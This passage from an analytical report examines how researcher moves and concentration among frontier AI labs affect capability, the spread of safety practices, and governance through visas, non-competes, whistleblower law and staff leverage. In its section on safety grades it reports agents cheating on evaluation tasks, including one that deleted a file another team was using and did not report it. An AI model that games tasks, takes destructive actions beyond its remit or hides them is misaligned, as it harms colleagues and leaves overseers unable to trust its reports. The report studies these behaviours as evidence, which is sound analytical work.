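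It is doubtful that the recruits caused even this small difference. The estimate compares companies within the same industry rather than following each company over time, so the difference could arise because better-run companies attract people from more advanced employers. Wang, Feng and Sun try to address this using differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements and, separately, the hiring patterns of the companies that recruits came from. Both methods give a positive effect that is larger than the original estimate, but Wang, Feng and Sun rely only on its direction.

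Their most striking result is that the gains come mainly from hiring from companies with "flat" hierarchies. But they measure flatness by dividing a company's total staff by its number of management levels, which can be at most 12. A company with 100,000 employees and ten levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and three levels scores 20. The measure therefore mostly reflects company size, and the result may mean only that recruits from large companies are more valuable.

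For frontier labs, the study is mainly useful as a warning about scale, because even thousands of moves produced a benefit too small to notice at any one company. However, sales at a bank or a retailer are a poor measure of what a researcher adds to a frontier model.

### How large and how fast an effect could be

The studies of scientists at least allow a rough estimate of a lab's loss. Suppose ten stars leave a lab of 1,000 researchers and nobody replaces them. Assume that each had 47 close collaborators, the average number of co-authors in the first study of star deaths, and that no two stars shared any. Assume also that the collaborators' output falls by 8% and that the lab's progress falls in proportion to its total research output. The estimated loss then depends mainly on how much more productive the stars were than their colleagues, which we can't learn for AI from any of these studies.

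| A star's own output, compared with a colleague's (all invented) | Loss of the stars' own work | Loss among collaborators | Progress lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.0% | 3.8% | About 2 weeks |
| 10 times as much | 9.2% | 3.4% | About 7 weeks |
| 50 times as much | 33.6% | 2.5% | About 19 weeks |

Labs' offers suggest they believe something like the last row. Matt Deitke's reported package was worth about 49 times Anthropic's average yearly cost per employee. But labs can be wrong, and the middle row already assumes a very large difference between people.

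All three estimates are probably too high for the first year, because the biologists' collaborators took three or four years to show a clear decline. A lab can also replace some of the people it loses, and their departure will slow its progress less if chips are the main limit.

The effect on a race between labs could be larger if the stars all joined the same rival. If they sped up the rival as much as their leaving slowed their old lab, the rival would close a gap of about 13 weeks in a year in the middle row's case. That could change which lab leads, since leads are usually short. But a lab that falls behind within weeks of losing a famous researcher was almost certainly falling behind already.

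## Whether safety practices spread when staff change employer

A researcher's move could change how carefully the new employer tests its models, even when the move's effect on capability is too small to measure. But "safety culture" is a vague term, and an analyst can track its spread only by choosing things an outsider can observe.

### What an outsider can observe

Four signs are reasonably observable: which tests a lab runs before a release, who has the authority to delay one, whether staff can report problems without being punished, and what share of staff work on safety. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers much of this and grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

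How a lab carries out a safety practice matters more than whether it has one. Nearly every large lab runs safety tests, but the institute also asked whether outside testers finish before or after the lab's own staff start using the model widely. One company answered "before" and another "after". The institute also looked at who can delay a release. It wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

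A lab can produce safety reports without having a safety culture. David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He resigned in October 2026 and told NPR that the company's culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). A measure based on counting safety reports would have given OpenAI the top score for those 12 launches. Robinson objected that the company works by trial and error, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

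A company may also have safety practices without a published safety framework. Z.ai has not published one, but it told the Future of Life Institute that it had run a live emergency drill within the past year and could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. The institute can't verify such answers, and it acknowledges that relying on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

### Three ways a practice can spread

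A recruit may carry a practice from one lab to another, for example by setting up the same tests the old lab used. Or people who already care about safety may gather in one lab, making it more careful and the labs they left less careful, even if nobody learns anything new. A lab can also copy a practice from a rival's published documents without hiring anyone.

Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If recruits carry practices with them, their new lab should adopt their old lab's specific methods, including unpublished ones, but only after the recruits arrive. If like-minded people are gathering at the new lab, it should become more careful in general. If labs copy each other's documents, published practices should spread regardless of who moves where.

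### Where safety staff went

Anthropic's founders were reportedly worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without sufficient safeguards (Nolan). But OpenAI had no safety framework for them to take with them when they left. It published its first in December 2023, almost three years after their departure and three months after Anthropic published its own.

Jan Leike is a clearer case of someone carrying work between labs. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to study how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and later that month joined Anthropic to work on some of the same problems. He took his research agenda with him, but it is less clear that Anthropic's practices changed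 as a result, since the company already had alignment researchers and a published safety framework. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, but he left after about six months, which is little time to change how a company works.

OpenAI has closed two more teams since then. In October 2024 it broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, as the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. It had set up a mission alignment team only a month earlier, to promote its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that this team had closed too, and Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, dates the news to February 2026. (Platformer's columnist discloses that his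 boyfriend works at Anthropic.)

These closures are poor evidence of how many safety staff OpenAI lost. All seven members of the mission alignment team moved to other teams in the company, where they may have spread their practices or lost their influence. In its 2026 survey response, OpenAI listed eight safety subteams and projects, including one on dangerous capabilities and one on detecting scheming by models.

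Some people leave without joining a rival. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week of each other that February. When someone leaves the industry, their lab loses experience and no other lab gains it. That loss may be greater at a young company. After three and a half years, Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees, so most of his colleagues can't have known the company as it was when he arrived.

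Some evidence suggests that like-minded people gather at Anthropic. Nolan reports that its commitment to safety appears to have attracted some leading engineers, although staff also mention flexible working and the freedom to choose their research. But many people with similar views have stayed at OpenAI. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI employees' political donations were closer to Anthropic's position than to their own leadership's. Donors may not be typical of the staff, but this suggests that a researcher's employer is a poor guide to their views.

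### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the easiest practice to trace because labs publish them with a date.

| Lab | First framework | What happened around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Worked with METR on the idea |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Followed Anthropic's framework and a British request for companies' safety policies |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Published days before the AI summit in Seoul |
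| Meta | February 2025 | Deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | The same deadline |
| Z.ai and Mistral | No full framework by June 2026 | Both had accepted the deadline |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No full framework by June 2026 | Neither had accepted it |

Staff moves do not explain this order well. Engineers mostly moved from OpenAI and DeepMind to Anthropic, but frameworks appeared at Anthropic first. If recruits had spread the idea, frameworks would probably have appeared at OpenAI and DeepMind before Anthropic.

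Copying fits the dates better, but the labs may also have been working in parallel. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was developing such a policy, so it could have started work before Anthropic published. People may also have spread the idea indirectly. In 2023 METR was part of a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. A table of moves between labs would not show this influence, because the people went to an outside organisation that then advised a lab.

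The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to publish safety frameworks. Of the four companies in the table that signed without already having a framework, two published one by the deadline. Neither of the two companies that hadn't signed published one. Six companies are too few to prove much, though, and the ones that signed may have been more willing to publish anyway. A deadline may also produce a framework without making it demanding. DeepMind's came out just before the summit, and the commentator thezvi, in *AI #65*, passed on early reports that it was unambitious.

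Law can't explain the first five frameworks, because no law required them at the time, but it probably explains some of the later changes. California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026, and the EU has its own rules for the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached.

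The idea has also reached China. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested models for several frontier risks and could not rule out that most were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks. The American frameworks were already public, so the lab could learn about them without hiring anyone.

Labs can also copy each other in weakening safety practices. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers, and some of the pledges now depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have replaced it. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) dates Anthropic's change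 to February 2026 and blames competitive pressure. Anthropic's founders were still running the company, so keeping the same people in charge was not enough to preserve the practice.

A lab can still pause training after losing safety leaders. Voss also reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's own framework. Leike and Sutskever had left more than two years earlier.

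### How many people work on safety

Labs rarely say how many safety researchers they have. When the Future of Life Institute asked labs how many technical staff were on their safety teams, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Z.ai's team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing a model's restrictions, rather than on longer-term research.

In March, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough outside estimate of how many people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the total as about 373, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 staff. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

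The 3.4% may be too high even if the count of 373 is right. Together, the two figures imply a total of about 11,000 staff. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 8,500 between them that month, which would leave only about 2,500 for DeepMind and xAI, and DeepMind alone probably had more than that. The definition of safety work is also unclear, and a different one could easily change the count.

On these figures, OpenAI employed 54% of the four labs' safety staff, which does not fit well with the idea that safety staff have gathered at Anthropic. DeepMind and Anthropic together would have had about 170. The HHI for safety staff is between 0.39 and 0.50, depending on how those 170 were divided. This is equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.6 labs of equal size.

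*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that companies, universities and non-profits have 604 full-time technical safety staff. Dividing 373 by 604 would put 62% of them at the four labs. That share is probably too high, because the analysis estimated some labs' staff numbers from their published research and may have missed people. Counting those people would also raise the total of 604.

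*How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* gives another rough measure by comparing the share of each lab's research output that concerns safety. OpenAI's share is higher than its reputation suggests and is rising, but the error ranges for different companies overlap or nearly do. The measure also favours labs that publish their safety work and keep their other research secret.

### What happens if safety researchers gather in one lab

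Gathering safety researchers in one place could make them more useful. They can divide up a large project, check one another's work and study a frontier model from the inside. If their lab publishes a good method, rivals can adopt it without hiring any of them. Anthropic has the highest grade in five of the index's six areas, and the institute praises its transparency and its research on misaligned models.

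But the labs that lose these researchers also lose people who might object to a risky release. As an invented example, suppose five labs have ten safety researchers each, and testing a new model properly takes six people. If 34 of the 50 gather in one lab and the other four labs keep four each, the large lab can take on a project that needs 30 people, which no lab could do before. However, the other four can no longer test their own models properly. Whether the field is safer then depends on how much of the large lab's work the others adopt.

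Concentration in companies as a group also leaves fewer outside experts to check what the companies say. Those who remain often depend on the companies for access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers need its approval to publish the results of tests done before a release. OpenAI and DeepMind have the final say over what their own reports include about such tests. An independent expert may therefore find a problem and be unable to publish it in full.

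### Safety grades and cheating rates

Labs score very differently on independent measures of safety. The Future of Life Institute's overall grades come from a panel of seven experts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

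| Lab | Grade, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Share of runs in which the model cheated, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Most of the cheating rates come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. The other five companies in the index scored between 0.33 (Mistral, F) and 1.32 (Meta, D+).

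Google DeepMind made both the model with a rate of 8.0% and the one with 62.8%. The gap between them is almost nine-tenths of the gap between the best and worst results in the whole test, so differences between labs' cultures can't be the main explanation for the range of results. This also weakens the case for crediting the low rates to the safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The order of the top two labs is also uncertain. Gray Swan averages the results of 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The difference between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's is less than 4 percentage points. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite order in July. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability tests, and 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the rates for cybersecurity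 tasks as 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 7.8% to 9.1% for two Anthropic models. AISI tested earlier models on different tasks, so both results could be right.

The grades have other weaknesses. They partly measure how much a company discloses, and the reviewers know which company they are grading. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two latest editions after recruiting heavily from other labs, but it also published a more detailed framework in that time. xAI, which was fourth in the previous edition according to Fortune (2025), fell to seventh after failing to return the institute's survey. Neither change is strong evidence of the effect of hiring. The latest grades also use evidence only up to 3 June 2026.

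None of these results can yet be tied to the movement of staff. Nobody has published a table of how many safety researchers moved between each pair of labs, and the cheating rates cover a single point in time. There are only a handful of labs, so almost any difference between them could explain the results, including money, model size and training methods. AISI believes that cheating depends largely on training techniques. A lab could improve its techniques by hiring someone, reading a paper or noticing the problem itself.

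### A study that could separate the explanations

A study could track specific practices instead of overall grades. Researchers would list about 20, such as giving outside testers a version of the model without safety filters, or finishing tests before staff use the model widely. They would date each lab's adoption of each practice from its reports and frameworks, then use career profiles and author lists to work out when safety staff moved and which practices their previous lab used.

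The basic calculation would be:

chance of adopting a practice = β × recruits' experience of it + lab effect + practice effect

Recruits' experience is the share of a lab's recent safety recruits who came from labs that already used the practice. The lab and practice effects are calculated separately for each quarter. The lab effect covers anything that makes one lab more careful in general, including an influx of people who care about safety. The practice effect covers anything that makes a practice popular everywhere, such as a new law or a widely read document. β then measures whether labs are especially likely to adopt the practices their recruits already know.

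For example, lab X hires 12 safety researchers from lab Y, which uses 10 of the 20 practices. Lab Z is similar to X but hires nobody from Y. Neither X nor Z uses any of these practices at the start.

| Practices adopted within a year (all figures invented) | Lab X | Lab Z |
|---|---|---|
| The ten that lab Y uses | 5 | 3 |
| The ten that lab Y does not use | 2 | 2 |

X adopts two more of Y's practices than Z does, but X and Z each adopt two of the other practices. This suggests that the recruits brought two practices with them. If X had adopted four of the other practices, the estimate would fall to zero, because X would have become more careful in general.

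X might still have hired from Y because it had already decided to work as Y does. DeepMind's non-compete clauses offer a way to check this. If the new lab adopts a practice while a recruit from DeepMind is still on paid leave under such a clause, it probably planned the practice before it hired the recruit. Team closures are useful too, because people then leave for reasons unrelated to the next employer's plans.

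The spread of unpublished practices would be the clearest evidence that staff carry practices to new employers, since a rival can't copy them from a document. But it is also hardest for outsiders to find out when a lab adopted these practices. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams. If other labs did the same, evaluators could record when each practice began without publishing the details.

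To link moves with cheating rates, the study would need the same tests on several models from each lab, before and after the recruits arrived. It should separate people who train models from those who write safety reports, because AISI's explanation implies that the first group has more influence on cheating. Even then, nine labs and a few dozen senior moves might show only whether the effect is positive, not its size.

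The data would be most useful if collection began soon. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a shared safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Once all three follow the same standards, it will be much harder to tell which practices arrived with a recruit.

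## Whether concentration makes governance easier or harder

A lab can change how it tests its models without recruiting anyone, because a government can order the change or the lab's board or staff can insist on it. Most proposals for government control of frontier AI would control chips rather than people. Whether governments could also control researchers depends on how easily they can detect researchers, count them and deny someone access to them.

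### Researchers compared with chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why chips suit regulation. They are physical goods that a government can identify and track, a few companies control key steps in making them, and engineers can measure their computing power in operations per second. The paper adds that human capital is much harder to quantify.

| Test | Chips | Researchers |
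|---|---|---|
| Can a government detect them? | Large clusters need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity | A researcher may need only a laptop until an idea is ready for a large test |
| Can it withhold them? | Export rules can stop a shipment, though smugglers get some chips through | A border officer can stop a person, but not an idea that the person has already shared |
| Can it count them? | Roughly, from sales and power use | Only after deciding who counts as a researcher |

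Chips are easier to govern than talent on all three tests, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's chips spanned a wide range, and rules based on the size of a training run become less effective as algorithms improve.

Chips and people differ most on the second test. If a lab sends a tenth of its chips to a rival, it loses them but could in principle get them back. If ten people know how to do something and one of them joins a rival, the other nine still know it, but now the rival does too, and no later rule can undo that. Restrictions on people can therefore delay the spread of a method but seldom prevent it for good.

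Controlling chips also indirectly controls researchers, because they can't do frontier work without a large cluster. This matters most if researchers and compute are hard to substitute for each other, which nobody has yet established. Unlike chips, researchers can also help a regulator by reporting what a lab is doing or refusing to take part in it.

### Visas and the H-1B fee

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. Its stated aim was to stop companies replacing Americans with cheaper foreign staff, not to govern AI, but it is a good example of how a flat fee affects employers when some are far richer than others.

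Employers typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 for an H-1B visa before the new $100,000 fee, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026). Spread over a three-year visa, the new fee is about $33,000 a year. That is 2.6% of what Anthropic spends on an average employee each year, but 42% of a hypothetical university researcher's $80,000 salary. A lab that really wants someone will pay the fee, but a university probably won't.

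The fee has had less effect on the labs than its size suggests. It doesn't apply to renewals or, generally, to people already in the country on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers. Few employers have paid it. The clearest change has been among outsourcing companies, whose registrations reportedly fell by 92% (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year*, 2026). The lottery began to favour well-paid workers in the same period, so that drop can't be attributed to the fee alone.

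The fee's legal position is unsettled. In December 2025 a federal judge ruled that the president could impose it under broad powers to restrict entry, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project records. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax that Congress had never authorised, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. A California judge has also thrown out the policies for carrying out the fee, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. In September Trump nevertheless extended the order until 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026)). The appeals were still open at that point, so the order's enforcement was in doubt.

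A proposed replacement would affect AI research more than the original order. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. That would include petitions for foreign students who have just finished a doctorate in the United States, whom the order mostly spared. Universities would not pay the new fee because they are exempt from the annual limit, but a start-up would have to pay as much as Google for each recruit.

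The original order also lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest. The immigration agency says such exemptions will be "extraordinarily rare", but concentration makes the power to grant them stronger. A government could offer each of five labs an exemption in exchange for, say, letting inspectors in, but it could hardly negotiate with 500 companies one by one. It could also use exemptions to reward labs for political loyalty.

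Labs can also hire foreign researchers on other visas, such as the O-1A, which the H-1B fee doesn't apply to. An important role at a distinguished organisation counts as evidence of extraordinary ability, so a researcher with a job at a famous lab can qualify more easily than an equally able one at an unknown start-up. Exceptional-ability visas can therefore increase concentration even though any employer can use them.

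Large companies can also move the job instead of the person. *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (Pavithran, 2026) reports that Alphabet is among the big H-1B users that have taken steps to expand in India. China's K visa doesn't require a job offer. American visa policy is powerful because so many of the leading labs are in the United States, but those labs are also the employers best able to open offices abroad.

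### Limits on leaving

Some governments try to control where their people work. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. American chip-equipment makers soon pulled their engineers out of Chinese plants. *The Wall Street Journal* found at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, so the rule put pressure on a small group who were hard to replace.

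This is the best example of concentration making controls on people effective. If only a few dozen people have a rare skill, a government can find them and threaten them with prosecution. But they can also change nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report later listed him as a Chinese national.

Extending the rule to AI research would be much harder. A chip factory is a large building whose owner and products are known, so an engineer can tell whether a job there is forbidden. But someone could use a phone call to advise a Chinese lab on how to filter data. Also, many frontier researchers in America are foreign citizens, and the rule would stop covering them if they left the country and gave up their green cards.

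China reportedly relies on less formal travel limits. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information* later reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such limits are easier to enforce when a country's best researchers work for a few employers, because officials can work through those employers instead of relying on border checks.

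The travel limits may also backfire. A Chinese researcher in California who expects to lose the right to travel has a strong reason not to go home. The limits keep researchers who have already returned in the country, but discourage others from following. They also don't stop ideas from leaving, since DeepSeek publishes detailed reports and lets anyone download its models.

### Acqui-hires and non-compete clauses

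Competition law acts on concentration more directly. A merger authority can block a lab from buying a rival, but a lab that mainly wants the rival's staff can hire them without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft did this with Inflection, a start-up that had trained its own models. It hired two of the founders and most of the roughly 70 staff, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models.

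American rules require companies to notify the authorities of large purchases of shares or assets. Hiring staff doesn't count as such a purchase, and companies can often structure a licence so that it doesn't count either. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took a broader view. It decided that a team and its know-how could amount to a business, so it could review Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too small a competitor to matter much.

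The merger thresholds allow this to happen repeatedly. In the invented field of 10,000 researchers, the largest lab has 40%. Absorbing a start-up with 70 of the researchers would raise the index by 2 × 40 × 0.7 = 56 points, well below the 100-point increase that triggers the presumption of harm. The lab could absorb several such teams, one at a time, without triggering it.

Concentration makes the test stricter for the largest lab, which would reach 100 points by absorbing 125 people, whereas a lab with 6% of the field would have to absorb about 830. This holds only if the authorities treat researchers as the market, which they have not done for frontier AI.

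The remedy is weak, though, because a court can order a company to sell shares but can't order people to go back to their old jobs. The buyer can't make them stay either. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought Noam Shazeer back to Google, and he left again 22 months later.

Non-compete clauses can delay researchers' moves between employers. California has refused to enforce nearly all of them against employees since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 it has treated them as void regardless of where the employee signed them. British courts enforce a clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest, so DeepMind can keep some departing researchers in London on paid leave when a lab in San Francisco could not. The British government consulted in the winter of 2025–26 on limiting or banning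 such clauses. In the United States, a court struck down a planned national ban in 2024, and the Federal Trade Commission dropped its appeal a year later.

A non-compete clause restricts a researcher more when there are few employers. A frontier AI researcher who can't join four named rivals may have nowhere left to do the work, while an accountant with the same clause could still choose from hundreds of other firms. The restriction can also continue after the information it protects has stopped being useful, since what a researcher knows about a training method may be out of date after a year.

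Whether a noncompete clause helps governance depends on what knowledge the researcher would have taken to a new employer. The clause delays the spread of dangerous knowledge and good safety practice equally. It also makes resigning in protest harder. California, where most of the American labs are, bans these clauses, which has the opposite effects.

Competition law can also hinder safety. A handful of labs could agree to stop recruiting one another's security staff, or to delay a risky type of model. American law treats a bare agreement between employers not to hire each other's workers as illegal, whatever the motive. An agreement to delay models might also be illegal unless a government approved or ordered it. Having fewer labs makes such agreements easier to reach, but also gives the authorities more reason to suspect them.

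### Inspecting a few labs

With fewer labs, a regulator has fewer places to inspect. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. At that pace, one team could examine four labs a year, and ten labs would need three teams. Few people can do this work, so the saving in staff is considerable. A regulator that sees all the labs can also compare them and notice when one has dropped a test that the others still run.

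But concentration also makes labs harder to punish, and a lab that knows this can expect a warning instead of a suspension. If a country's best models come from two equal labs rather than five, suspending one removes half of the supply instead of a fifth, and the customers who object may include the army and the tax office.

Regulators also need staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies being regulated. Ordinary American civil servants earn at most a little under $200,000 a year, less than a sixth of Anthropic's average cost per employee. At that salary, the regulator can recruit people early in their careers or people who are already rich. Both groups may be excellent, but the first may hope to work at a lab later and the second may still own shares in one. Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen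 this way without bribery.

A few labs may be easier to regulate when their interests differ than when they act together. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for certain disasters, and the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill that Anthropic had endorsed. Two cases can't prove much, and SB 53 might have become law without Anthropic's support because it was milder.

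Staff can also leave for companies that the rules don't cover. SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, and its stricter duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by Ilya Sutskever, raised about $3 billion without selling a product. A company like that could employ some of the best researchers and stay below the revenue threshold for years. Strict duties for large labs might encourage researchers to leave, although nobody has shown that they have.

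A start-up still needs chips, which it usually rents from a few cloud companies. A regulator could require those companies to report any customer that rents a very large cluster. The regulator would then learn about the new lab when it begins to train big models, but not while its founders are still working out what to train.

### What staff have done so far

The largest show of employee power in the field came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Within five days, Altman was chief executive again and most of the board had left.

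This shows that staff can overturn a decision at the top of a frontier lab, but not that they will use that power to make a lab more careful. The board they defeated belonged to a non-profit whose job was to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. Besides loyalty, employees had a financial reason to oppose the board, because the crisis threatened an upcoming sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

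The next well-known letter had far fewer signatures. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, called for a "right to warn" about the risks of AI. They asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish people who go public when other channels fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers of AI don't involve breaking the law.

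A month earlier, Vox had revealed that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would give up that much, which may explain much of the gap between 13 signatures and 700.

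The law has since moved some way towards the letter's demands. Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities or a manager about a serious danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

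The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors don't qualify, and a researcher who notices something alarming while training a model may not either. If safety staff are 3.4% of the workforce, as Olson roughly estimates, the law may leave out most of the people who would see a problem first. The EU covers a wider range of workers. Since August 2026 its general whistleblower rules have protected people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of its AI law.

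Concentration makes whistleblower protection laws more useful in one respect, because a single report can reveal what a large part of the industry is doing. But it also makes retaliation more frightening, because even if the law protects an employee's current job, it can't make the three or four other labs hire them later.

### Anthropic's employee shares

Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote. It will issue Class E shares, which carry no right to dividends or other economic benefits, to employees other than the co-founders. How much influence the vote gives employees depends on who else has one.

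Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as those of ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

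Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees could help the founders overrule the trust, which is supposed to protect the public, much as OpenAI's staff helped Altman. Or, if the founders can't overrule the trust alone, employees could side with it by refusing to support them. Employees' shares don't let them stop a release or choose a chief executive by themselves.

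Four of the company's seven founders can decide most votes, so anyone who wants to change its course knows whom to persuade. But if those four are wrong, few people can correct them.

### When a threat to quit is credible

Employees without a decisive vote can still threaten to leave. For the threat to be credible, the employees must prefer leaving to staying if the lab refuses their demand, and the lab must expect to lose more from their departure than from giving in.

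Shares that an employee has not yet earned weaken the first condition. Suppose a hypothetical researcher earns $2 million a year and will receive another $20 million of shares by staying for four years. Resigning on principle to take a university job at $200,000 a year would cost the researcher $27.2 million over those four years. A rival lab could eliminate that cost by matching the salary and replacing the shares, but the only employers rich enough to do so are other frontier labs, which may be building the same thing the researcher objects to.

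Shares that employees already own make it easier for them to leave quietly than to force the lab to slow down. Someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign, and Hill estimates that up to 2,800 people at Anthropic have at least that much on paper. But anyone who still holds the shares loses money if a public dispute lowers the price. The 2023 letter from OpenAI staff was much easier to sign because its demand would protect the value of their shares.

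The second condition depends on how many people act together. One departure rarely delays a lab by much, so each employee may wait for others to go first. A joint letter solves this problem if everyone can see the number of signatures growing. This is easier to arrange in one company with a few hundred researchers than in a field spread across many employers, so concentration helps staff in this respect.

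AI agents may take that advantage away. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers threaten to quit unless the company delays a model by two months. If every researcher does the same amount of work, and agents do three times as much as all the researchers combined, the 300 do 7.5% of the lab's work, down from 30% without agents.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Share of research lost if 300 quit | Progress lost in a year |
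|---|---|---|
| The lab has no agents | 30% | 3.6 months |
| The remaining staff can direct all the agents | 7.5% | 0.9 months |
| Each person can direct only three agents | 30% | 3.6 months |

The lab should accept the two-month delay in the first and third cases and refuse it in the second. The threat therefore depends on how much supervision agents need. They currently need a lot, so leverage has probably shifted from researchers who mainly write code to those who set priorities and judge results.

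That leverage may not last. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as closing the loop, meaning that AI improves AI with less and less human help. If the plan succeeds, the company will need its researchers' consent far less. Employees who want to use a threat to win lasting rights, such as a guaranteed role for outside inspectors, would do better to make it while the lab still depends on them.

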